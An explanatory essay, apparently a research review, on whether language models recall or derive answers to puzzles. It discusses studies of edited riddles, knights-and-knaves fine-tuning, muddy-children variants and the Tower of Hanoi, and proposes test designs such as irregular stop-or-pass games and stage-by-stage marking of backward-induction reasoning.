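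Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, training them further on a set of puzzles, usually 1,000 with the same number of people. They calculated the score on both these puzzles and new ones. GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all of the easier training puzzles. Memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people, and were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones. Slips therefore can't explain the whole score, and the models had evidently memorised many answers.

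But they had also become better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles with one number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. In an earlier version of the paper, Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no working. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this kind, so the model can't have remembered the answers. Randomly guessing all eight identities would be right only once in 256 tries.

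Llama 3 8B improved even when trained on answers that each gave at least one person the wrong identity. It could not have done so by repeating memorised answers, though it may have learned from the identities that were still correct. GPT-4o mini did not improve in a similar test.

As Llama 3 8B trained, its memorisation score rose, but it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. Both can happen because the model was solving more puzzles. For example, suppose it first solves 40 out of 100 puzzles and fails 30 of those after the change, then later solves 90 and fails 45 of those. The score rises from 0.30 to 0.45, while the failure rate among solved puzzles falls from 75% to 50%.

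These results make it hard to sort models into those that reason and those that remember. A model may have memorised the answer to a puzzle and also be able to work it out. If it gives the old answer to a variant with one rule changed, it has recalled that answer, but it might have derived the new one under a different prompt. A model that solves new puzzles may still answer the famous ones from memory. A tester should therefore judge the model on each puzzle and prompt, not only as a whole.

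### Newer models

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) reported a similar test with 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy comes to town on Friday, stays three days and still leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the horse's name is no longer needed to explain the answer.

Nine models answered each version ten times. On average, they correctly answered 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the edited ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drops, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest. About nine in ten errors on the edited riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

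The researchers also linked the errors to memorization of particular riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the edited version. A general weakness at literal questions would not explain this pattern.

However, the models answered without extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for only one sentence of explanation. The results show how strongly familiar text can affect a model's immediate answer, but they are weaker evidence about a reasoning model that can work through a puzzle at length.

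Reasoning models did better in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which used altered false-belief tests. These tests are stories in which the reader has to predict what a character with a mistaken belief will think or do. The models failed completely on only two kinds of alteration. In one failure, Claude's reasoning called the problem a classic false-belief test, which looks like recall. The paper offers another explanation, that a solver has to picture the scene to see why the altered detail matters. A model could therefore read the changed words correctly and still miss their significance.

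The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on edited famous puzzles. The nearest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in November. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four closely related prompts. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and related questions, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

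That drop need not involve recall. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Most of the questions also have little to do with remembered solutions. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions rather than editing famous puzzles, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception.

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says frontier models improved significantly on the benchmark over the previous six months. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June.

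For one-rule variants, the benchmark is mainly useful for estimating how often strong models slip on easy questions. A single wrong answer may be a slip, so a tester should ask each variant many times. Suppose a model gives the original puzzle's answer to a trivially edited version in five of 20 runs. If the model slips 3% of the time, five or more slips would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, so the familiar text would be a more likely cause.

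### Treating the change as a typing error

A model that gives the old answer may be treating the new condition as a mistake. People misremember riddles and mistype numbers, and an assistant is often most helpful when it answers the question they meant to ask. In that case, the answer of 98 coins would reflect a judgement about what the user meant, and the model might still be able to derive 97.

The objection is strongest when a small edit makes the question pointless. Few people would ask how a cowboy could arrive on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday unless they had misquoted the riddle. Fascendini and colleagues also gave the riddles to 100 adults, who answered 80.5% of the edited versions correctly but only 50.5% of the originals, so most of them took the edited wording literally. But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle in question, and someone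 who has never heard the original can't suspect a misquotation. A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals well.

The objection doesn't explain some of the models' errors. In one of the puzzles that Malek and colleagues used, four people weighing 90, 80, 60 and 40 kg want to cross a river with 20 kg of supplies. The boat carries 100 kg in the original and 300 kg in the unpuzzle, where one crossing is enough because the total load is 290 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated the total, noted that it was within the limit, and answered that they needed five crossings. If it had treated 300 as a misprint of 100, it should have kept every load to 100 kg. Instead it sent the two heaviest people across together, at 170 kg, so its plan overloads the original boat and takes four more crossings than the unpuzzle needs.

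Other errors are harder to interpret. When Xie and colleagues made knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the fine-tuned models got almost every puzzle wrong. The researchers suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and so disregard the new definition. But a model might also treat the swap as a mistake, especially after training on many puzzles with the usual definition.

A tester can check this by adding a statement to the prompt:

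> The wording of this puzzle is intentional and contains no mistakes. Answer it exactly as written.

If the model still gives the old answer, it probably wasn't correcting a supposed error. If it switches to the new answer, it may have stopped correcting the user, or the statement may have led it to process the puzzle more carefully and apply a condition it had missed.

To help distinguish these cases, the tester can start a separate conversation and ask the model to solve the puzzle as written, name any apparent mistake, and solve the corrected version too. A model that had deliberately corrected the threshold should be able to identify "more than half" as the apparent mistake and give both 97 and 98. The request also invites closer reading, so the answers show what the model can do when prompted rather than what it did the first time.

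The statement about wording could also bias a model against the familiar answer, even when that answer is correct. The tester should therefore add the statement to the original puzzle and to a control with the same answer, such as the version in which a pirate left alone loses the coins. If the model stops answering 98 on either of these, the statement has introduced this bias, and the model's new answers to the real variants are less convincing.

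It also helps to word the changed rule so that it doesn't look like a mistake. "More than half" is easily mistaken for a misquotation of the usual rule, so the puzzle can say "more than half, so a tied vote fails", which makes the change clear without revealing the solution. When marking, the tester should separate answers to the original puzzle that state an assumption ("I take this to be the standard puzzle") from those that don't, because only a stated assumption shows that the model detected a difference.

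### Changing a rule in a recursive puzzle

No published test seems to take a famous backward-induction puzzle, keep its story, change one rule and check whether models' answers change accordingly. The comparison between Nim and Fibonacci Nim comes close, but Fibonacci Nim is itself a known game and may simply be harder.

*Beyond Memorization* changes a rule in a different kind of recursive puzzle, about what people know. Each child in a group has a muddy or clean forehead and can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks the children whether they know if they are muddy themselves. If only one child is muddy, that child sees no mud and knows at once. If two are muddy, each sees one muddy child. When that child doesn't know in the first round, the other realises that they must be muddy too. Each case depends on the previous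 one, so *k* muddy children find out in round *k*.

In the changed version, each child sees only a random selection of the others, so the simple formula no longer works. Most of the models analysed did well under the usual rule, in both familiar and new stories, but accuracy fell sharply for all of them under the changed rule. The paper takes this as a sign that they rely on familiar patterns. But the changed puzzles are also harder, because a solver has to keep track of what each child can and can't see, so the drop in accuracy doesn't establish that the models were recalling patterns.

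Comparing the stories within the changed version is more informative, because the logic is identical. GPT-5 did better in the new stories than in the classic ones, which is consistent with the familiar text misleading it. GPT-5 nano did better in the classic stories, so the familiar text seems to have helped it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly in both, so its main problem was probably the harder logic.

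A tester could make the same comparison with the stone game and its calendar version. Suppose the game starts with 25 stones and whoever takes the last one wins. If players may take 1, 2 or 3 stones, the right first move is to take 1, which leaves 24. If they may take 1, 3 or 4, the only winning move is to take 4, which leaves 21. The calendar version starts on 2 March, and the player who reaches 27 March wins. The right first move is to 3 March under the usual rule and to 6 March under the changed one.

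Suppose a model's accuracy were as follows:

| | Stones | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Moves of 1, 2 or 3 | 98% | 95% |
| Moves of 1, 3 or 4 | 55% | 85% |

The rule change would lower accuracy by 10 points in the calendar game and 43 in the stone game. Both games require the same calculation, so the extra 33-point drop would suggest that the familiar story was leading the model towards the old answer or formula. If accuracy under the changed rule were 55% in both games, the calculation might be hard for the model, or the model might have recognised the calendar game as a version of the stone game and applied the old formula to both.

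A trivial variant helps distinguish recall of the familiar solution from mistakes in working backward. If players may take any number of stones from 1 to 25, the first player wins by taking them all, without any calculation. A model that still takes 1 is following the familiar solution. If the model takes all 25 but fails when the allowed moves are 1, 3 and 4, taking 1 every time would suggest it is using the old formula, while a mixture of 1 and 3 would look more like mistakes in working backward.

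## Making the recursion longer or irregular

Adding stones or pirates gives a solver who works backward more stages to compute. But if the stages follow a regular pattern, as in the stone game and the puzzle with 500 pirates, a solver can use a formula to skip them, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the solver worked backward. A wrong answer to a long puzzle is also hard to interpret, because a solver who does compute every stage has more chances to make a mistake.

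An irregular puzzle is a better test. If every stage has its own numbers or conditions, the solver has no formula to recall and has to compute the stages, even when there are only a few.

### A game with four decisions

Players A and B take turns, starting with A. On each turn, the player can pass or stop the game. Each player tries to get as many points as possible and expects the other to do the same.

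| Decision | Player to move | Payoffs (A, B) if that player stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 1 |
| 2 | B | 2, 4 |
| 3 | A | 6, 2 |
| 4 | B | 1, 3 |

If nobody stops, both get 5.

At the fourth decision, B gets 3 by stopping and 5 by passing, so B passes. At the third, A gets 6 by stopping and 5 by passing, so A stops. That would leave B with 2, so B stops at the second decision and takes 4. A would therefore get only 2 by passing at the first decision, so A stops there and takes 3.

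If B's payoff at the third decision rises from 2 to 5, A still stops there. But B now gets 5 by passing at the second decision and 4 by stopping, so B passes. A therefore passes at the first decision, which leads to 6 instead of the 3 from stopping.

A's own payoffs are the same in both games, so any shortcut that uses only those payoffs gives the same first move in both and is wrong in one of them. Heading for A's largest payoff fails in the original game, and stopping at once, the familiar answer to the centipede game, fails in the changed one.

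Other small changes have less obvious effects:

| Change to the original game | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Decision 3 | Decision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | stop | stop | stop | pass |
| B gets 5 at decision 3 | pass | pass | stop | pass |
| A gets 4 at decision 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B gets 6 at decision 4 | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| A gets 4 at decision 3 and B gets 6 at decision 4 | stop | stop | stop | stop |

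Cutting A's payoff at the third decision from 6 to 4 makes A better off, because A would then pass there, so B would be willing to pass too, and both would end up with 5. Raising B's payoff at the fourth decision to 6 changes A's first move if A's payoff at the third decision is 4, but not in the original game. A solver has to do the comparisons to tell which numbers matter.

A program can generate any number of such games with random payoffs. If there are no ties, A should stop at once in an average of 29 out of 72 games, or about 40%, so a model that always passes would be right about 60% of the time. The tester should use equal numbers of games where A should stop and where A should pass, or ask for all four choices, which a random guess gets right one time in 16.

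### Muddy children and common knowledge

The muddy-children puzzle also has a regular and an irregular form. Each case depends on a simpler one, as in the pirate puzzle, but this isn't strictly backward induction because nobody chooses between payoffs. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) states the usual assumptions that the children are perceptive, intelligent and truthful, and that they all answer at the same time.

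Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have muddy foreheads. Their father announces that at least one of them has mud on their forehead. Each child can already see that this is true, but the announcement makes it common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Before the announcement, Alice can't rule out that she is clean. If she were, Bob would see no mud and wouldn't know that there was any, so Alice can't be sure that he knows. Once their father has spoken in front of both of them, she can be sure. When Bob then says in the first round that he doesn't know whether he is muddy, she can tell that she is muddy. Without the announcement, Bob would have given that answer whether she was muddy or clean.

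*Grounded Continuation* (2026) lists the possible states in a case with three children, where Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. There are eight combinations of muddy and clean foreheads, and the father's announcement rules out the one in which everyone is clean. In the first round nobody knows their own state. That rules out the three combinations with a single muddy child, who would have seen two clean foreheads and known. Four combinations remain, and it is now common knowledge that at least two children are muddy. In the second round Alice and Bob each see only one muddy child, so each knows they are muddy too, while Carol sees two muddy children and can't tell. Alice's and Bob's answers leave only the true combination, so in the third round Carol knows she is clean.

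Now suppose that Bob can't see Alice, and that everyone knows this. Again, nobody knows in the first round whether they are muddy. This rules out that Alice alone or Carol alone is muddy, because either would have known. But it doesn't rule out that Bob alone is muddy, because he can't see Alice and so wouldn't have known.

In the second round Bob knows that he is muddy. He can see that Carol is clean, and if he were clean too, Alice would have known in the first round. Alice still doesn't know whether she is muddy, because Bob would have given the same answers either way. No later answer can help her, so she never finds out.

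Alice sees the same two foreheads as before and hears the same answers in the first round. The usual formula, that two muddy children learn they are muddy in round two, is still right for Bob but wrong for her. A solver has to work out what Bob could have inferred from what he saw.

### Seven stories and 1,400 puzzles

In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund use this contrast to test nine language models. The model plays one of ten people and must answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether it has the property in question. Three of the stories are classics, about muddy children, wise men with coloured hats and islanders with blue eyes. The other four are new, about a building inspection, a health screening, an Olympic qualifying round and a singing contest.

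The researchers generated 1,400 puzzles. For each story, they made 100 regular puzzles, in which everyone sees everyone else, and 100 irregular ones, in which a random table determines who sees whom. A program computes the correct answers by tracking the possible states.

The regular puzzles have a formula. If the father says that at least *q* children are muddy and *k* actually are, the muddy children work out their own state in round *k* − *q* + 1 and the clean ones a round later. With five muddy children and an announcement of "at least three", the muddy children know in round three and the clean ones in round four.

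Gabay and colleagues argue that the usual distinction between memory and reasoning is too coarse. They describe pattern-based reasoning, in which a model recognises a puzzle as a version of a familiar template and applies the template's solution. They contrast this with deriving the answer from what each person sees and from the earlier answers. Memorisation is the limiting case of pattern-based reasoning, in which the model has seen the exact puzzle before and has nothing to adapt. This is close to treating answer recall as an extreme form of rule recall.

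The five models in the main analysis all did much worse on the irregular puzzles. On these puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 did better in the new stories, while GPT-5 nano did better in the classic ones. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly in both.

The proposed explanation for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 is that a classic story triggers misleading associations. The words "muddy children" may bring up the usual formula, which fails when some children can't see each other. A new story is less likely to do this. For GPT-5 nano, the proposed explanation is that it relies more on recognisable templates. But the template's formula doesn't work in an irregular puzzle, so the familiar story must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the setting easier to understand.

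The prompts make the regular puzzles easier than they look. The researchers ask the model only in the round when its character first has enough information, and the prompt describes earlier answers by group, for example by saying that the muddy children knew and the clean ones didn't. After an "at least" announcement, the answer is always yes if nobody has known so far and no if the muddy children already have, so a solver can get these puzzles right without counting. The irregular prompts list earlier answers by each person's number, so neither this shortcut nor the formula works.

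The prompt also tells the model to answer first and explain afterwards. A reasoning model can still work through the puzzle before answering, but other models have to answer immediately. The researchers dropped models that did no better on the regular muddy-children puzzles than always giving the most common answer, but apparently made an exception for Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison. Such a poor result would be surprising for a model of its strength if it had used extended reasoning.

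### Separating the missing formula from the extra work

The irregular puzzles also take much more work, which could lower accuracy by itself. With ten children, there are 1,024 combinations of muddy and clean foreheads. In a regular puzzle, a solver can track only the number of muddy children, which is between 0 and 10. In an irregular one, the solver has to track which children are muddy and read a table with 100 entries.

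Gabay and colleagues accept that these puzzles are inherently more complex than regular ones. But they argue that unfamiliarity must also contribute to the difficulty, because both kinds rest on the same logic and most published puzzles are regular. Unfamiliarity may well contribute, but one puzzle can still take longer to solve than another with the same logic.

A control should keep the amount of work the same and change only whether a known formula applies. One such control uses three children, each of whom may or may not see each of the other two. This gives 64 patterns, only one of which is the standard puzzle. Every pattern involves eight combinations, which a reasoning model can easily list. The standard puzzle should come with the same kind of table of who sees whom, so that it is equally hard to read. If accuracy still falls on the other patterns, the missing formula is the more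 likely cause.

Some irregular ten-person puzzles are easy. For example, if at least eight of ten children are muddy and you can see two clean ones, you must be muddy. Comparing accuracy on such puzzles and on longer ones would show how much the amount of computation matters.

The stop-or-pass game avoids the problem more simply. With four decisions, a centipede game and an irregular game both take four comparisons to solve. If a model gets 99% of the centipede games right and 70% of the irregular ones, extra computation can't explain the gap.

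The models in the main analysis are also old. Four of the five date from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4.6. The results don't show whether a current model could handle all 1,024 combinations.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment with longer puzzles is in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens in most experiments, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

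One of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, starts with a stack of disks of different sizes on one of three pegs. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest to its destination, then the *n* − 1 smaller disks on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

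Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that their accuracy fell to about zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached and passed this point, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

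In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat for two, the solution takes 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle, typically making a wrong move around the fourth crossing, even though it could list 31 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi.

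Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river crossings with many pairs are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. That explanation doesn't fit the failure with three pairs very well, because this version is the jealous husbands puzzle with different characters, and its solution is widely known. The new characters may have made it harder to recognise. The river crossing also requires a search among possible moves at each step, while the Tower of Hanoi has a simple routine. The solver moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and the rules allow only one move of another disk in between.

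This routine makes the standard Tower of Hanoi a poor test of derivation at any length, because a model can follow it without working out the recursion. Starting with the disks scattered would be a better test. Suppose the largest of three disks is on peg A, the middle one is on B and the smallest is on C, and the goal is to get all three onto C. The largest disk can move to C only when the other two are on B, so the first move takes the smallest disk to B. The full solution takes five moves. The standard three-disk puzzle takes seven, and its first move takes the smallest disk to C.

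### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is a comment on the Apple paper that appeared within days of it and was written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as later saying that the comment was meant as satire, but some of its objections were sound.

The clearest objection concerns the river crossing puzzle. The Apple experiment included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, so models got no credit even if they correctly said so. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version, explaining that six pairs need a bigger boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They also pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. Those failures support their main claim about this puzzle, but they don't justify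 the original scores for six or more pairs.

Lawsen also argued that the lists of moves were too long for the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13, so the revised Apple paper omits anything above 12. But the models failed well before that limit. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen had initially calculated a limit of six or seven disks by assuming that models wrote out the whole list again at every step, but later corrected this.

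The corrected comment argues instead that models choose to stop early, and cites a model that said it was shortening its list to save space. This can't fully explain the failures, because a model that merely stopped early would have produced a correct but incomplete list. Shojaee and colleagues checked every move and found that, with eight disks, the first error typically came after about 40 or 50 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models. None of the answers were cut off, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 still reached their limit at about seven or eight disks.

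Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. The result shows that the models knew the recursion, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the program is a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why they didn't allow tools.

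Shojaee and colleagues' own experiment with supplied algorithms is open to a related objection. When they put the recursion for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before, as we would expect if the models had already learned the recursion and were making mistakes in carrying it out. They reply that supplying an algorithm didn't help with a less familiar puzzle either, one about swapping coloured checkers. But that algorithm tries possible moves and backs up when they fail. This leaves the search to the model, so it is a weaker test of whether the model can follow instructions. *LEAD* (2026) has a better design, which gives the model the optimal strategy for both puzzles and records wrong moves separately from incorrect updates to the board.

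The dispute leaves the question of recall largely open. The models knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but failed to write out long solutions. Neither fact shows whether they could derive a solution they hadn't seen.

### Why accuracy can fall suddenly

Shojaee and colleagues took the sharp fall in accuracy as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) state more explicitly the assumption that, as puzzles get longer, accuracy should fall gradually if a model reasons and collapse if it matches patterns. They tested six models on nine puzzles and found sudden falls, often of more than 50%.

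But a formula in their paper undermines this assumption. If a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, it gets a list of *L* moves right with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. Since *L* doubles with every disk, a solver that always uses the correct method will also fail quite suddenly.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real errors don't quite follow this formula. Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides which earlier tokens to use. Slight inaccuracies in attention add up over a long text, and when the total passes a threshold the model writes a wrong token. In the simplest version of their theory, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

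1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *r* measures how noisy the model is. The full version has a second parameter, for the number of ways in which the model can plausibly go wrong, which is set to two here.

The table compares two imaginary solvers who know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. One has an independent 0.5% chance of making a mistake on each move. The other follows Raju and Netrapalli's formula, with *c* as the number of moves and *r* = 0.00005.

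| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with independent slips | Accuracy with accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 26% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% | 2% |

The solver with accumulating errors performs much like the models in the Apple experiment. It solves the puzzle almost every time with five disks and almost never with nine, even though it uses the same method for both.

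Raju and Netrapalli tested their theory on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi and reversing a list. The theory fitted the results well in most cases, but the results deviated systematically from it in some, and it failed completely in one. So accumulating errors could plausibly explain many failures on long tasks, though not all.

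Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out one source of errors, the randomness with which models normally choose each token. They ran DeepSeek-R1 without it, and accuracy still collapsed. With eight disks, accuracy was slightly higher with randomness, at 18.2%. But removing randomness doesn't remove the inaccuracies that Raju and Netrapalli describe, because the token the model rates most likely can be wrong.

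Counting shows the same pattern. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count repeated items. One frontier model was almost always exactly right up to 317 items and then failed within a narrow range. Across 294 sets of measurements, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range a tenth as long as the model's limit. The limit also depended on format, and one model could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 with a less common symbol. Counting involves no strategy, so a sudden failure on a long puzzle can't by itself show that a model has failed to understand the recursion.

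### Newer models and longer tests

Newer models also fail when tasks become long enough. The newest models Utsho and colleagues tested, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, are about a year old. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models, Sol and Opus, on reasoning problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, each solved 3 of 100 problems at a depth of 127. At a depth of 255, Sol solved one and Opus none. When the models could write and run code, accuracy on deep problems reached 88%.

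These problems are far longer than the five-pirate puzzle or a game with four decisions, so the failures don't suggest that current models would struggle with the shorter ones. If the puzzle has a standard program that the model could recall, the success with code has the same limitation as Lawsen's test. For an irregular puzzle, the model has to translate the particular rules into code, so success is good evidence that it understood them. But the program then does the backward induction, so a tester who wants to know whether the model can do the induction itself should turn tools off.

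Length is most useful when the tester increases it in regular and irregular games together. Suppose a model solves the following shares of stop-or-pass games, where a solution means the right choice at every decision:

| Decisions | Centipede games | Irregular games |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 96% |
| 8 | 99% | 92% |
| 16 | 99% | 85% |

The scores on the irregular puzzles match those of a solver that works backward and makes a mistake at 1% of decisions. If they were already near 50% with four decisions, occasional mistakes wouldn't plausibly explain them. The centipede scores don't fall, which suggests that the model recalls "take at once" there instead of comparing payoffs. So this model would seem to derive the answer only when it has no rule to recall.

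Wrong answers can also help show which method a model used. If a solver works backward and makes one mistake, say at the tenth of 16 decisions, its last six choices should still be right and its first nine should follow from the mistake. The tester can check this by putting the wrong choice into the program and running the induction from there. If the model's first nine choices match the program's, it probably worked backward and made one mistake. If its errors are scattered and don't follow from one another, it probably used another method or guessed.

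## Checking the written reasoning step by step

Errors in an answer can show how a model worked, but when the answer is correct, the tester has to read the written reasoning to learn more. Backward induction produces a result for every subgame, and a program can compute all of these results in advance. The tester can then check whether the model wrote down each result, got it right, and used it in the next step.

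Economists had earlier applied the same idea to people. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) recorded which numbers people looked at while deciding what to offer in a bargaining game.

### Money behind boxes

Two players bargain over $5.00 for up to three rounds. Player 1 first offers player 2 a share. If player 2 refuses, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and player 2 makes an offer. If player 1 refuses that, the sum shrinks to $1.25 and player 1 makes the last offer. If player 2 refuses it, both get nothing.

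Suppose both players care only about money. In the third round, player 1 can keep practically all of the $1.25, because player 2 would otherwise get nothing. So in the second round, player 2 has to offer player 1 $1.25, which leaves $1.25 for player 2. In the first round, player 1 therefore offers $1.25 and keeps $3.75, which is the solution given in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer, Johnson and colleagues, 1993). The opening offer equals the second sum minus the third, and the first sum doesn't affect it as long as it is large enough to cover the offer.

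The researchers hid the three sums behind boxes on a computer screen. Players could open the boxes as often as they liked, but only one at a time. The software recorded the order in which they opened the boxes and the time they spent on each. The sums changed slightly from game to game, so players couldn't rely on remembering them.

Crawford (2006) reports in *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* that untrained players spent 60% to 75% of their looking time on the first sum and only 5% to 10% on the third. They also mostly moved forward from earlier rounds to later ones, whereas backward induction starts from the last round. He found that 19% of them never looked at the second sum and 10% never looked at the third. Those players can't have used backward induction, whatever they offered, because they never saw a number it requires.

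The average offer was $2.11, much closer to an equal split of $2.50 than to the equilibrium. To test whether this was generosity, the researchers also had people play against a computer they knew would follow the equilibrium. Offers fell only to $1.84, then to $1.22 after the researchers taught the players backward induction. The lesson didn't cover which boxes to open, but afterward the players tended to look at the last sum first and work back. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited computation explains most of the gap between $2.11 and the equilibrium, and fairness some of it.

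Johnson and colleagues found that trained players didn't always make the equilibrium offer of $1.25. When they bargained with untrained people, offers ended up about halfway between that and $2.11. The trained players could do the induction, but an untrained opponent might well refuse $1.25.

According to Crawford, hardly anybody disputes that people who use a method must look up the numbers it depends on. The order in which they look is weaker evidence, because a person could open the boxes in any order, memorise the sums and calculate afterwards. The order was still informative here, since untrained players who looked more at the later rounds, or moved backward more often, made offers slightly closer to the equilibrium.

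A step missing from a language model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than an unopened box, because the prompt normally contains every payoff and the model may have used one without mentioning it. A tester can get closer to the original experiment by leaving the payoffs out of the prompt and giving the model a tool that returns one at a time. A model that makes its offer without requesting the third sum hasn't derived the offer, while one that requests all three has the numbers it needs but may not have used them properly.

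### Marking a five-pirate solution

Consider an invented solution to the five-pirate puzzle:

> With two pirates left, P2 keeps all 100 coins. With three left, P3 gives P1 one coin and keeps 99. With four left, P4 has to beat that, so he gives P1 two coins and keeps 98. With five left, P5 gives one coin each to P3 and P1 and keeps 98.

The final division is correct, so a tester who checked only the answer would give full marks. The table compares each stage with the answer key and with the stage before it.

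| Pirates left | Correct division, fiercest first | Division in the working | Correct? | Follows from the previous stage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | yes | first stage; follows from the rules |
| 3 | 99, 0, 1 | 99, 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 99, 0, 1, 0 | 98, 0, 0, 2 | no | no, because P2 would accept one coin |
| 5 | 98, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 98, 0, 1, 0, 1 | yes | no, because P1 would refuse one coin |

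The last row is the most revealing. If P1 expected two coins from P4, he would vote against a proposal that gave him one, and P5 would go overboard with only two votes out of five. Reasoning correctly from the mistaken stage, P5 would buy the votes of P3 and P2, who would both get nothing from P4. He would still keep 98 coins, but P2 would get a coin instead of P1. The division in the working matches the famous solution instead, which suggests that the solver remembered it.

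To fill in the "correct?" column, the program compares each stage with the answer key. For the last column, it takes the division that the model wrote for the previous stage, right or wrong, does one step of backward induction from there, and checks whether the result matches the model's current stage. A wrong stage that follows from an earlier mistake is evidence that the model was working backward. If a stage is correct but contradicts the one before it, that is evidence that the result came from somewhere else.

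A reasoning model may try a division, reject it and try another, so the tester should mark the one it goes on to use. The model may also skip a stage, which the tester should record as missing rather than wrong. Asking for every stage in a fixed format makes marking easier but also tells the model to work through the stages. The tester should therefore let the model answer freely first, then ask for the fixed format in a new conversation.

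The full reasoning isn't always available. Boye and Moëll (2025), in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, could read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but not that of OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. A tester who sees only a summary or a final explanation can still grade the argument, but a missing step is very weak evidence that the model skipped it.

### Benchmarks that mark the steps

*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) marked 17 models step by step in eight games, including Connect Four, checkers and poker. It divided each decision into two or three smaller questions and used programs to compute the correct answers. For example, in Surround, where each player steers a growing line and tries not to crash, the model had to report what was in the four neighbouring squares, list the moves available, and decide whether each led to a path with at least ten empty squares.

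GPT-4o scored only 0.52 out of 1 on these questions. Across the models, scores on the smaller questions predicted game results well, so the questions evidently measured something relevant to good play.

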